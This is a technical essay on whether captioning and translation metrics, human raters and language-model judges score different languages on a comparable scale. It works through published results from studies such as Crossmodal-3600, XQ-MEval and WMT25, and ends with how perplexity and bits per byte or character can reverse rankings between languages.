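Rare-word weighting can increase the disadvantage of languages with many word forms. Suppose a system writes "a cat in the house" and the reference is "a cat near the house". In Turkish, the output is *evde bir kedi* and the reference is *evin yanında bir kedi*. Assume "cat" and "house" occur in the captions of 36 images, "in" and "near" in those of 900, and "a" and "the" in nearly all. If only single words are counted, the English score is 0.96, because both heavily weighted words match. In Turkish, *evde* (in the house)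 and *evin* (of the house) are different words, so only *kedi* (cat) matches and the score is 0.49.

Turkish also spreads "house" over several forms, so each form is rarer than the English word. If *evde* and *evin* occur in the captions of only 12 images each, the mismatch gets more weight and the score falls to 0.39. A stemmer that reduced both forms to *ev* would raise it to 0.98. The original CIDEr used stemming, but CIDEr-D dropped it so that systems would have to produce the correct forms.

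Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr only on English captions, with raters in the United States. The raters saw two captions at a time and chose the one more similar to a reference. With 24 references per image, CIDEr matched the raters' choice in 82% of pairs, while a second round of human judgments matched it in 90%. CIDEr's accuracy kept improving up to about 50 references per image.

### The same pictures with different references

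Most languages in Crossmodal-3600 have only two reference captions per image. For each language, Thapliyal and colleagues looked for 100 photographs from places where it is spoken, but they had to choose all of the Hindi ones from the worldwide pool. The annotators, who also read English, first rated English captions that a model had written for 15 of the images. This taught them the intended style, a plain description of what is visible. They then saw the same images without the English captions and wrote their own in the language they were annotating.

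Captions written in the common style still differ in length, averaging 5 space-separated words in Quechua and 18 in Vietnamese. Much of the difference arises because Quechua builds long words and Vietnamese puts a space after every syllable. It still affects the metric, because 4-grams make up a quarter of the score in both languages, although a five-word caption has only two of them and an 18-word caption has 15.

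Some of the variation probably comes from the annotators. Spanish and Romanian are related languages with similar grammar, but the Romanian captions average 88 characters and the Spanish ones 56. The best model, BB+CC, has a CIDEr score of 0.425 in Spanish and 0.188 in Romanian. Thapliyal and colleagues also tested it on COCO, a set of photographs with English captions, using machine translations of those captions as references, and it scored 0.962 in Spanish and 0.832 in Romanian. The Spanish score is 2.3 times the Romanian one when people wrote the captions separately, but only 1.2 times when the references have the same content. This suggests that the Romanian references explain much of the larger gap.

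Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, and the published statistics show about one "word" per caption in each. If the CIDEr program had also split captions at spaces, a Chinese output would match a reference only if the two were identical. Matching one of two references would score 1.25 on CIDEr-D's scale, so BB+CC's average of 0.202 in Chinese would require about one output in six to be identical to a human caption. That is hardly plausible, so some program presumably split the text into words or characters. Thapliyal and colleagues mention removing punctuation and capital letters but do not name a segmenter.

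A later paper, *CONCAP* (Ibrahim, Ramos and Kementchedjhieva, 2025), used separate programs to split Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Hindi captions into words. Its Chinese CIDEr scores, multiplied by 100, are 21.7 for its own model and 20.2 for BB+CC. The BB+CC score is the same as in the original paper, so *CONCAP* probably copied it. If the two papers split Chinese differently, that could account for the 1.5-point difference.

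Larger differences between models within a language are more informative. Ibrahim and colleagues list an earlier model, mBLIP, at 80.3 in English and 6.5 in Chinese, while their own scores 72.4 and 21.7. The models' ranking reverses between the two languages, and this result holds as long as both models were scored by the same procedure within each language.

### Similar preferences but unequal CIDEr gains

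Thapliyal and colleagues also compared CIDEr with human preferences. They trained four models, including BB, which learned from translated COCO captions, and BB+CC, which first trained on about three million web images with translated captions. For each of 600 images, three raters compared captions from two models. The preference margin is the percentage of images on which most raters preferred one model, minus the percentage on which most preferred the other.

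The published table appears to have its two model columns swapped. As printed, its negative numbers would mean that BB beat BB+CC in every language, but the absolute scores show the opposite. In English, for instance, BB+CC scores 0.584 and BB scores 0.297.

The last column below gives the CIDEr gain that corresponds to a ten-point preference margin. The estimate comes from a straight line through zero, fitted to the published results for all six pairings of the four models.

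| Language | BB | BB+CC | CIDEr gain | Preference margin for BB+CC | CIDEr gain per 10 points of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.297 | 0.584 | 0.287 | 38.9 | 0.074 |
| Spanish | 0.194 | 0.425 | 0.231 | 36.5 | 0.066 |
| Hindi | 0.098 | 0.197 | 0.099 | 36.5 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.115 | 41.2 | 0.028 |

With 600 images, sampling error is at most about eight points either way, so the four preference margins are practically the same. Yet the CIDEr gain is almost three times as large in English as in Hindi, so a CIDEr point represents a different amount of improvement in each language. A developer who judged progress by CIDEr points would conclude that the extra training had helped English far more, although raters preferred the new model about equally often in both languages.

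This conclusion is limited because the margin measures only how often a model won. "Slightly better" and "much better" both count as a win, so the Hindi captions could have improved by a smaller amount on just as many images. Different people also rated each language.

Percentage gains fit these preference margins better, since BB+CC's score is between 2.0 and 2.3 times BB's in all four languages. But they fit poorly for a third model, Lg, which scores 13% to 15% higher than BB in each language, while its preference margin ranges from 2.0 in Hindi to 11.8 in Chinese.

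### Ranking models with native or translated references

These experiments were meant to show that CIDEr can replace human raters when developers compare models. Across 65 comparisons in 32 languages, differences in CIDEr correlated at 0.88 with the raters' preference margins. Every comparison counts twice in this figure, the second time with the models swapped, which raises the correlation whenever the model with the higher CIDEr score is also the one the raters preferred.

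The reported correlation across the four languages in the table is 0.90. Calculated separately for each language, it is 0.96 in English and at least 0.98 in the other three. Combining the languages lowers the correlation because the same preference margin corresponds to different CIDEr gains in different languages. The results therefore support using CIDEr to rank models within a language, but not to compare scores or gains between languages.

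Thapliyal and colleagues recommend their native captions over machine-translated ones. In 41 additional comparisons, the raters' preferences had a correlation of 0.84 with CIDEr on the native references and −0.44 with CIDEr on COCO with translated references. However, the researchers had mostly chosen comparisons in which the two scores disagreed or the differences were small, so one of the scores was bound to correlate poorly with the raters' preferences. The COCO scores also came from different photographs from those the raters saw.

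In a fairer test, described in a footnote of the paper, Thapliyal and colleagues machine-translated the English captions of their own 3,600 images into the other languages and used the translations as references. CIDEr scores then agreed with the raters' judgments about as well as they did with the native captions. Translations from German, Greek, Hebrew, Hungarian and Swahili also worked about as well, and sometimes slightly better. The researchers suggest this is because their raters cared more about information than fluency, and CIDEr is not very sensitive to fluency either.

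Translated reference captions would give every language the same content to match, apparently without making the ranking of models less accurate. They would not correct for differences in word length or the number of word forms, and they would omit details that speakers of a language tend to notice but English speakers don't.

### What speakers of different languages mention

In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) studied the Crossmodal-3600 captions in seven languages. They translated all the captions into English with GPT-4 so that grammar and word division wouldn't affect the comparison, and had another model list the objects, attributes and relations in each caption. Native speakers checked a sample and judged that the translations preserved 98% of the important information.

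On average, captions in two languages shared 63% of objects and 40% of relations. The Japanese captions for an image mentioned 2.5 attributes, such as colours and sizes, compared with 1.3 in English. Captions from three languages together covered 46% more objects than captions from one language. This figure may be too high, because the English set has only two captions per image, so a combination of three languages also has an extra caption. Two speakers of the same language also describe a picture differently, so not all variation comes from language or culture.

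A training experiment gives better evidence that the content of captions differs systematically between languages. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one captioning model on captions from different languages, again translated into English. They scored the outputs with SPICE, which measures the overlap in objects, attributes and relations. The results below are for captions from Google's captioning service, but human captions produced the same pattern.

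| Original language of the training captions | SPICE with English references | SPICE with references translated from Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.271 | 0.229 |
| Japanese | 0.212 | 0.266 |

Every output and reference here is in English, so differences in vocabulary, grammar and tokenisation between languages cannot explain the gaps. The first model appears worse at "Japanese" and the second worse at "English" because each has learned to mention what its training captions mentioned. A model trained mainly on English captions may therefore get a lower score when scored against Japanese references, even if its Japanese is fluent and its descriptions are accurate.

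### Keywords for local knowledge

Recent tests of culture-aware captioning measure whether a model recognises local people, places and customs. Overlap metrics are unsuitable for this because a fluent caption can match most of the reference and still miss a key name. *MELLA* (Gao, Fei and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a Saudi prince that one model described as a man in traditional Arab clothing. The description is correct, but an Arabic speaker might want to know who he is.

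MELLA contains images from websites in eight languages, along with their alt-text, the short descriptions that website authors write for them. To measure cultural knowledge, Gao and colleagues extract keywords from the alt-text, using the same kind of rare-word weighting as CIDEr, and check whether they appear in the model's output. They also had volunteers compare the captions InternVL2-8B wrote before and after it trained on MELLA.

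| Language | Keyword accuracy before training | Keyword accuracy after training | Preferred the trained model | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1.1% | 15.6% | 80.8% | 0% |
| Russian | 1.2% | 8.4% | 15.6% | 69.3% |
| Korean | 0.5% | 5.1% | 90.5% | 1.3% |
| Thai | 3.7% | 4.5% | 95.4% | 0% |

Gao and colleagues say that the human results agree strongly with the automatic ones. In seven of the eight languages, keyword accuracy rose and the volunteers preferred the trained model. But the size of the gain in accuracy is a poor guide to how strongly they preferred it. Russian had the second-largest gain, yet the volunteers clearly preferred the original model, while Thai had the smallest gain and the strongest preference for the trained model. The rank correlation between the gain and the net preference for the trained model is −0.29, although eight languages are too few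 to show a real negative relationship.

One reason may be that keywords measure only part of a caption's quality. Russian was also the only language in which the trained model's BLEU score for detailed descriptions fell, so the model may have named more people and places in Russian while writing worse captions.

Keyword accuracy is also hard to compare across languages. An exact-match search would not match *Москва* (Moscow) in the alt-text with *в Москве* (in Moscow) in the output. Average alt-text length ranges from 6 in Serbian to 30 in Korean, and the images come from different websites in each language. A low score in Serbian therefore does not necessarily mean that a model knows little about Serbia.

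### Model judges for Bengali culture

A language model judging captions can accept different wordings and word forms. *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on captioning 1,152 images of Bengali culture in Bangla, English, Hindi, Urdu and five Bangla dialects. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each caption for relevance, clarity, conciseness and creativity. The models also answered multiple-choice questions about the same images.

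| Language | Average caption score | Average accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 59.7 | 59.4% |
| Hindi | 53.1 | 54.0% |
| Bangla | 50.6 | 57.4% |
| Urdu | 50.4 | 50.1% |

Models appear to write better captions about Bengali culture in Hindi than in Bangla, but to answer questions about it less well in Hindi. Sayeedi and colleagues think models know Bengali culture well enough to write a general description in Hindi but have more trouble with detailed questions. The judge may also be more lenient in Hindi. Two experts scored 100 of its decisions at about 91 out of 100 for accuracy and reasoning, but all of those decisions were in standard Bangla.

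The researchers also had GPT-5 mini score the captions, and the two judges' scores had an average correlation of about 0.7 across the nine languages and dialects. This correlation does not rule out a bias between languages, because it would stay the same if both judges added ten points to every Hindi caption's score.

The dialect results have the same uncertainty. GPT-4.1 mini's caption score falls from 56.2 in standard Bangla to an average of 41.4 in the dialects, while its accuracy on questions falls only from 61.2% to 58.9%. Writing in a dialect is probably harder than choosing an answer, so some of the fall may be real, but the judge may also mark down unfamiliar spellings. Dialect speakers could write equally good captions in each variety to test whether the judge scores them equally.

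### Scoring captions without references

CLIPScore avoids differences between references by comparing the caption directly with the image. It uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers and learn to give matching pairs similar lists. With v as the list for the image and c as the list for the caption, the score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

*Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (Gomes, Zerva and Martins, 2025) tested multilingual versions of this metric in ten languages. After fine-tuning, its rank correlation with human ratings was between 0.83 and 0.84 in every language. However, people had rated only the English captions. Gomes and colleagues machine-translated the captions, used an automatic quality check to choose the best of up to 25 translations, and assumed that the original ratings still applied. The results therefore show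 that the metric's scores still correlate with the original ratings when captions are translated well, but not that they match Korean speakers' ratings of captions written in Korean.

As with ROUGE, the metric could rank captions correctly within each language but score each language on a different scale. Comparing scores on the translated data would test this directly, since captions and their accurate translations should get the same average score.

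The metric is also less accurate in languages that the networks handle poorly. In one test of matching captions to photographs, the fine-tuned version was correct 86% of the time in Turkish, 78% in Tamil and 65% in Swahili. Translating the captions into English and using an English-only version raised accuracy to 85% in Tamil and 70% in Swahili but lowered it to 79% in Turkish. The captions and photographs differed between languages, so some may have been harder to match. But the improvement from translation suggests that the multilingual metric is weak in Tamil and Swahili. A low score for a Swahili caption could therefore result from an error in the metric rather than in the caption.

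Reference captions can still influence a metric that scores captions without them. Gomes and colleagues fine-tuned their metric partly on Crossmodal-3600, so it may have learned what the annotators in each language tended to mention. This also means the metric is not an independent measure of captions on that test.

### Comparing models within one culture

*Culture-Aware Humorous Captioning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids cross-language comparisons. Its models write humorous captions for 1,000 images, once in English for a Western cultural context and once in Chinese for an Eastern one. People score a fifth of the captions and a language model scores the rest, on six qualities including humour and cultural fit.

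Xu and colleagues' own model averages 6.63 out of 10 in the Western setting and 6.66 in the Eastern one, but these figures do not show that it is equally funny in English and Chinese. Xu and colleagues mainly compare results within one setting, either between different models or between the same model with and without an instruction about the cultural context. For cultural fit in the Western setting, for example, their model scores 6.63 and the model it is based on scores 5.49.

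This restriction suits their judge, because they tested it only on choosing the better of two captions. However, it leaves unanswered whether a model is better in one language than in the other.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the design also makes it hard to separate language from culture, because every Western caption is in English and every Eastern one is in Chinese. Adding Chinese captions for the Western context and English captions for the Eastern one would help separate them, but the judge would still need to apply the same standard in both languages.

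## Rescaling metric scores so that equal quality earns equal scores

Developers of systems that translate into dozens of languages usually want one number per system, so they calculate a metric for each language and take the average. In *Nsanku*, Moore, Owusu and colleagues (2026) did this for 19 language models and 43 Ghanaian languages, using sentences from Bible translations. They averaged BLEU and chrF for each language, then averaged those averages over all 43. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 26.9 and Mistral 7B last with 12.0. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, also combines scores over groups of languages.

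In an average like this, scores that vary more have more influence on the ranking. Across the 19 models, BLEU ranges over 20 points and chrF over 10, so BLEU counts for about twice as much. Languages can have unequal influence for the same reason. If model Y beats model X by half a point in each of 42 languages but loses by 25 points in the 43rd, X has the higher average. That ranking is reasonable if X is far better in the 43rd language, but not if the metric only spreads scores out more widely there.

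To find out whether a metric does this, one needs translations that are known to be equally good in several languages.

### The same number of errors in nine languages

*XQ-MEval* (2026) creates such translations by damaging good ones. It starts with 102 English sentences from FLORES and their human translations into Chinese, Japanese, Lao, Vietnamese, Indonesian, French, Spanish, Sinhala and German. GPT-4o then introduces four kinds of error: added information, omissions, mistranslations and phrases left in English. In a Japanese sentence about a UN camp in Haiti, for example, "waste" becomes "food supply".

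Each error had to count as major under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which annotators mark every error and deduct points for it. The version used here deducts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, up to 25 per sentence. Native speakers rejected errors that didn't change the meaning or that affected the rest of the sentence. Six languages had two reviewers each, while Lao, Vietnamese and Sinhala had one each. The researchers then combined the approved errors to make translations with zero to five errors, and scored them with nine metrics, using the undamaged translation as the reference.

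If a metric had the same scale in all nine languages, translations with three errors would get the same average score in each. COMET gives them 85.9 in Sinhala and 74.5 in French. Even Sinhala translations with five major errors score 79.6, above the French ones with three. *XQ-MEval* calls this cross-lingual scoring bias.

The bias depends on the metric as well as the language. xCOMET, a later metric from the same family, scores Sinhala translations too low. It gives Sinhala translations with one error 69.7 and German translations with three errors 74.0. A reader therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that Sinhala scores are too high.

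The table covers seven of the nine metrics. The first two columns of figures give the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the nine language averages as a percentage of their mean. The last column is calculated from the published averages and explained below.

| Metric | Variation with one error | Variation with five errors | Spread between languages, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-22 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 0.33 |
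| spBLEU | 1.5% | 10.0% | 0.34 |
| BLEURT | 1.6% | 13.8% | 0.61 |
| xCOMET | 10.0% | 28.7% | 0.93 |
| COMET | 2.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 |
| MetricX | 22.8% | 24.0% | 0.95 |
| chrF++ | 7.6% | 16.2% | 1.30 |

All of these except spBLEU and chrF++ are learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. CometKiwi predicts them without a reference translation. Most of the learned metrics still vary considerably across languages, even though they don't count matching words.

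### Which metrics are the most uneven

The percentages cannot be used to rank the metrics, because they depend on where each scale has its zero. MetricX runs from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for a terrible one. Good translations therefore have a low mean score, so small differences are large percentages of it. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) inverts MetricX scores with the formula 1 − score/25, so that higher is better. Applying this formula here reduces MetricX's variation with one error from 22.8% to 2.5%, the same as COMET's, without changing how the metric treats each language.

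A better unit is the effect of one error. COMET falls by an average of 4.3 points for each additional error, and its standard deviation between languages at three errors is 4.1 points. So the typical difference between languages is about as large as the effect of a major error (4.1/4.3 = 0.95). The last column of the table gives this ratio for each metric. At three errors, COMET and spBLEU both vary by about 5% between languages, but COMET's bias is almost three times spBLEU's when measured in errors.

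*XQ-MEval* probably understates the bias of spBLEU and chrF++. Its damaged translations copy the reference word for word except where GPT-4o inserted an error, so spBLEU still averages 47 after five major errors. Real translators choose other words, endings and word orders, and these are the main reasons overlap metrics treat languages differently. The damaged translations leave out nearly all of this variation, so the results don't show that spBLEU is fairer in practice.

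The high figure for chrF++ comes mainly from Chinese and Japanese, where translations with one error score about 75. Such translations score 87 in Lao and 90 or 91 in the other six languages. When chrF++ counts matching words, it may treat a whole Chinese or Japanese sentence as one word, so a single error would prevent the sentence from matching. Plain chrF would probably show a smaller gap.

Five errors may also lower quality more in one language than another, for instance if GPT-4o inserted longer phrases. The sentences can differ too, because errors that overlap cannot be combined, which leaves French with only 198 possible translations with five errors, compared with 558 for Lao. *XQ-MEval* therefore also looked at real translations that annotators had rated with MQM. Only German and Russian had suitable data, but in these languages too the metrics, especially xCOMET, gave different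 scores to translations with similar ratings.

### How training data shapes a learned metric's scale

Part of the bias probably comes from the human ratings used to train learned metrics. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that average ratings in the WMT data range from 0.51 for German to Czech to 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali. Such differences can arise because some languages had better systems or more lenient raters. A metric trained on these ratings can learn to give high scores in one language and low ones in another, regardless of the translation.

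To test this, Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET after removing some of the English–Chinese ratings, then scored the same Chinese translations each time. With all the ratings, the average score was 0.770. It rose to 0.789 when they removed the lowest quarter of the Chinese ratings and fell to 0.751 when they removed the highest quarter. Removing the lowest quarter also raised the scores of German translations, from 0.770 to 0.783, although the German training data had not changed.

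The scores COMET gives to bad translations also differ between languages. Unrelated but fluent sentences average 0.37 in German and 0.43 in Chinese, and empty translations get 0.34 and 0.39. Scores depend on the software version too, with an outdated one giving a system 0.80 in German and 0.91 in Chinese, while the current one gives the same translations 0.84 and 0.86. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that COMET scores for different translation directions are not comparable.

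### Z-scores from translations of known quality

*XQ-MEval* proposes to correct the scores before averaging them:

z = (score − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the metric's scores in one language. The researchers calculate them from the damaged translations, sampling 102 from each of the six quality levels and repeating the sampling ten times. Because every language has the same mix of quality levels, a high μ means that the metric gives higher scores in that language to translations of the same quality.

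The example below uses BLEURT scores, which fall from 81 to 40 in French as the number of errors rises from one to five, but only from 83 to 62 in Indonesian. System B makes fewer errors on average than system A, yet its average score is lower because errors reduce scores more in French than in Indonesian. For simplicity, the z-scores use only the published averages for one to five errors.

| System | Errors in French | BLEURT in French | Errors in Indonesian | BLEURT in Indonesian | Average errors | Average BLEURT | Average z-score |
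|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 67.4 | 4 | 64.6 | 3.0 | 66.0 | −0.09 |
| B | 3 | 56.2 | 2 | 74.6 | 2.5 | 65.4 | 0.19 |

The z-scores correctly put B ahead, but the method doesn't always work. Suppose A makes one error in French and five in Indonesian, and B makes two and three. B is still better by half an error on average, but A wins on z-scores as well, by 0.22 to 0.17. In Indonesian, BLEURT drops by 8.6 points between one and two errors but by only 2.4 between four and five, and z-scoring can't correct this unevenness because it only shifts and rescales the scores.

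A second weakness is that σ mixes the effect of errors with noise. Suppose each error lowers the score by 5 points in two languages, but scores for translations with the same number of errors have a standard deviation of 5 points in one language and 10 in the other. Over zero to five errors, σ is then about 9.9 in the first language and 13.1 in the second, so the same error lowers the score by 0.51 standard deviations in one and 0.38 in the other. The correction creates a difference that wasn't there before. Dividing by the average number of points lost per error would avoid this.

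### How much the correction helps

In each of 100 trials, *XQ-MEval* assembled ten artificial systems from the damaged translations and compared their ranking by average metric score with their ranking by number of errors. With all nine languages, the correction raised COMET's average agreement with the error ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, from 0.89 to 0.93. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so COMET put about 1.6 pairs in the wrong order on average, down from 2.5. MetricX's tau rose from 0.83 to 0.88 and CometKiwi-22's from 0.90 to 0.91.

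For individual translations, COMET's correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.48. Much of the disagreement therefore remains after the correction.

*XQ-MEval* tests these correlations only for the seven learned metrics, not for overlap metrics. It also plots spBLEU and chrF++ scores, and the lines for the nine languages are closer together after normalisation. However, μ and σ values calculated from lightly edited references would be a poor guide to BLEU scores for real translations, which are far lower.

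The correction has had one small test on real system outputs, in German and Spanish. The researchers took μ and σ for a newer version of CometKiwi from the damaged sentences and applied them to translations that people had rated with MQM. The correlation between the CometKiwi and MQM rankings of systems rose from 0.45 to 0.47, which is too small a gain to show that the method works on real translations.

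### Z-scores from ordinary system outputs

Few languages have translations of known quality from which to calculate μ and σ. Calculating them from the systems' own output instead removes real differences between languages along with the bias. In the invented example below, the metric is unbiased, and every system really is 30 points worse in Lingala than in French.

| System | French score | French z-score | Lingala score | Lingala z-score |
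|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1.2 | 60 | 1.2 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 70 | −1.2 | 40 | −1.2 |

After rescaling, the systems appear equally good in both languages. The French z-scores would be the same if the three systems had scored 81, 80 and 79. A language in which the systems are nearly tied therefore influences an average as much as one in which they differ greatly, and some of that influence is noise.

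*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* uses a similar method to combine several metrics into one ranking. For each metric and language pair, it subtracts the median system's score and divides by the distance between the best system and the 25th percentile. It then averages the metrics and rescales the result so that the best system gets 1 and the last gets the number of systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT gets 1.0 for translation from English into both Czech and Egyptian Arabic, although its xCOMET scores are 0.639 and 0.388. The method is a sensible way to rank systems within a language pair, as the organisers intended, but it cannot show whether Shy-hunyuan-MT translates equally well into both languages.

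### Do human raters use the same scale?

*XQ-MEval* treats equal MQM scores as equal quality. This is more justified for MQM than for most ratings, because annotators mark specific errors rather than give an overall impression, and the deductions are the same in every language. But annotators still have to decide whether an error is major or minor, and those working in different languages may judge this differently. A language with many word endings also offers more opportunities for minor errors, and five wrong endings that leave the meaning clear lower the score as much as one mistranslation that reverses it.

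MQM is also expensive. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) used it for only two language pairs and used Error Span Annotation (ESA) for the others. In ESA, people mark errors and then give the translation an overall score. WMT (2026) judges automatic metrics by their correlation with ESA scores. An overall score is cheaper, but it again depends on each rater's own standards.

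Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) measured those standards in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* and found that they can differ a great deal. Professional translators for 14 languages rated how well translations preserved the meaning, on a 1-to-5 scale called XSTS. All of them also rated the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each with one machine translation and one human translation. If the agreed average for these pairs was 3.0 and a language's raters averaged 3.2, Licht and colleagues subtracted 0.2 from all of that language's scores.

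| Translation into English from | Raw rating | Adjusted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 | 4.64 |
| Bosnian | 4.75 | 4.73 |
| Portuguese | 4.61 | 4.65 |
| Bulgarian | 3.70 | 4.19 |

The Hindi raters were lenient and the Bulgarian raters strict, so the adjustment reduces the gap between the two languages from 1.24 points to 0.45. The shared pairs work like the anchor questions that link school tests in different countries, but they measure raters' strictness rather than pupils' ability.

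There is no true score to check the result against, so Licht and colleagues compared the ratings with spBLEU. For translation into English, where spBLEU scores all the systems against the same references, the correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.95. For translation from English, it rose from 0.71 to 0.77, but spBLEU is less comparable in that direction.

The adjustment adds the same number to every score, so it corrects the zero point but not the unit. Licht and colleagues also tried setting the unit with a second fixed point, the rating of human translations, but the correlations were slightly lower. That version assumes the human translations are equally good in every language. Both versions assume that people who are strict about English sentences are just as strict when they compare a translation with its source, and Licht and colleagues acknowledge that it is fair to question this. *No Language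 Left Behind* (2022), which describes a translation model for about 200 languages, uses the same scale and a shared calibration set to compare human ratings between language pairs.

### Do model judges use the same scale?

Even when one language model replaces different raters and follows the same written instructions for every language, it can still score the same answer differently across languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested this with English questions and answers and professional translations of them into 22 other languages. Four models rated each answer from 1 to 5, and their average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. For two other judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, the gaps were 0.55 to 1.28 points.

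The judge models usually gave higher scores for the same quality in languages with less text on the web. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models represent good writing less precisely in these languages and so apply a looser standard. They found that scores were higher where the model was less certain about the text, but uncertainty did not fully explain the difference between languages.

A judge can have this bias and still usually choose the better of two answers. One reward model in the study, a model that scores answers for use in training, chose correctly in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones scored above a fixed cutoff. These were answers to general requests, not translations, so the bias may be larger or smaller for translation judges.

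*XQ-MEval* used damaged translations in Chinese, Spanish and Japanese to test a language model instructed to follow MQM and a metric fine-tuned from a language model. Both gave substantially different scores in the three languages for the same number of errors.

The WMT25 results also show how much a comparison between languages can depend on the choice of judge. GPT-4.1, Command A and CometKiwi all rate Shy-hunyuan-MT as good, but they differ on whether its Egyptian Arabic is worse than its Czech. GPT-4.1 gives it 89.4 in Czech and 75.0 in Egyptian Arabic, a gap of 14 points. The gap is 7 points with Command A, another model acting as judge, and CometKiwi gives both languages the same score.

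Better judges may not make scores comparable across languages. Lavie et al. (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that large language models did well at scoring whole systems, while metrics that use a reference were better at scoring individual segments. *North Small Translate* argues that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human ratings and that strong language models should replace them. These findings support using language models to rank systems, but not to compare scores between languages.

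### How large a difference has to be

A more modest approach is to find how many points a system must gain before people notice the improvement. If researchers knew this number for every language, they could compare gains across languages even without a shared zero point.

*Beyond Correlation* (Lo, Knowles and Goutte, 2023) used four years of WMT results to estimate the probability that human ratings of two systems differ significantly, given the difference in their metric scores. For a difference of 2 BLEU points, which researchers often treat as a clear improvement, the probability was only 56%. It was 70% at 5 points and 91% at 10. The table shows the differences needed for a probability of 80%.

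| Target language | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0 | 6.2 | 0.33 |
| Twelve languages, including Czech, German and Bengali | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.07 |
| Chinese and Japanese | 8.0 | 3.8 | 0.08 |
| Inuktitut | 4.5 | 6.2 | not tested |

By this standard, an improvement of 4 BLEU points is probably noticeable in Czech but is only half of what is needed in English. COMET-22 is even less consistent, with a threshold almost five times as high for English as for the twelve other languages.

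Besides the metric's scale, the thresholds reflect how many sentences people rated and how much they disagreed, since both affect whether a difference is statistically significant. Noisier English ratings would therefore raise the English threshold. Lo and colleagues also found that thresholds varied widely by kind of text. For BLEU, the threshold was 10 points for news and 22 for conversations.

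Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, measured how often a metric and human raters prefer the same system, using 6,530 pairs of systems covering 94 languages. For 80% agreement, the better system needed a lead of 2.3 BLEU points or 1.6 chrF points on average. Thresholds were similar for translation into and out of English, whereas Lo and colleagues found large differences. The results may not conflict, because agreeing on which system is better is easier than finding a significant difference, and the two studies compared different kinds of systems. Many of the pairs in the newer study were successive versions of one system, for which a lead of 2 BLEU points matched human preferences about 90% of the time. For unrelated systems, like most of those at WMT, the figure was about 55%, barely better than chance.

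Even in this larger study, chrF behaved differently for Chinese, Japanese and Korean than for other languages. Kocmi and colleagues did not have enough data to calculate a threshold for each language pair, so their published thresholds are averages over all pairs. Using these averages to compare a gain in Korean with a gain in German would again assume that a one-point gain means the same improvement in quality in both languages.

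## Measuring how well a model predicts parallel text

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, so evaluators can use it to calculate the probability of an existing text, such as a human translation. The model doesn't generate any text, so evaluators don't need to count overlap between an output and a reference. If two texts are translations of each other, a model that is equally good at both languages should predict them about equally well.

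### Negative log-likelihood and perplexity

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text adds up a cost for each of its n tokens:

NLL = −Σ log₂ P(token | all earlier tokens)

A token adds 1 bit to the total if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, 3 bits if the probability was 1/8, and 0 bits if it was 1. The total is also the number of bits needed to store the text with a compression scheme based on the model, so lower is better.

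In *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) compared these totals for translations of the same sentences. They reason that if the total is higher in one language, either that version contains more information or the model predicts it less well. The model has to predict every word in full. Otherwise, replacing rare words with a symbol for "unknown" could lower its total.

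Many papers report an average instead of the total. The most common is perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(NLL/n)

A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Other papers divide the total by the number of characters or bytes. When two models with the same tokeniser predict the same text, all these averages rank them in the same order as the total does, but the order can change when the comparison is between languages.

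### How dividing by length reverses a ranking

In the example below, the totals and token counts are invented. The averages use the real numbers of characters and bytes, including spaces.

| Sentence | Total bits | Tokens | Bits per token | Bits per character | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I like cats | 30 | 3 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Я люблю кошек | 33 | 6 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 我喜欢猫 | 28 | 3 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 2.3 |

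The total is lower in English than in Russian, but all three averages make Russian look easier. The perplexities are 1,024 in English and 45 in Russian. Chinese has the lowest total but by far the highest average per character, because its text has only four characters.

Bytes, like characters, are not a neutral unit for comparing languages. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) explains that UTF-8, the usual text encoding, takes about one byte for an English character, two for an Arabic one and three for a Hindi, Chinese, Japanese or Korean one. A model's loss per byte therefore depends partly on how computers store each script.

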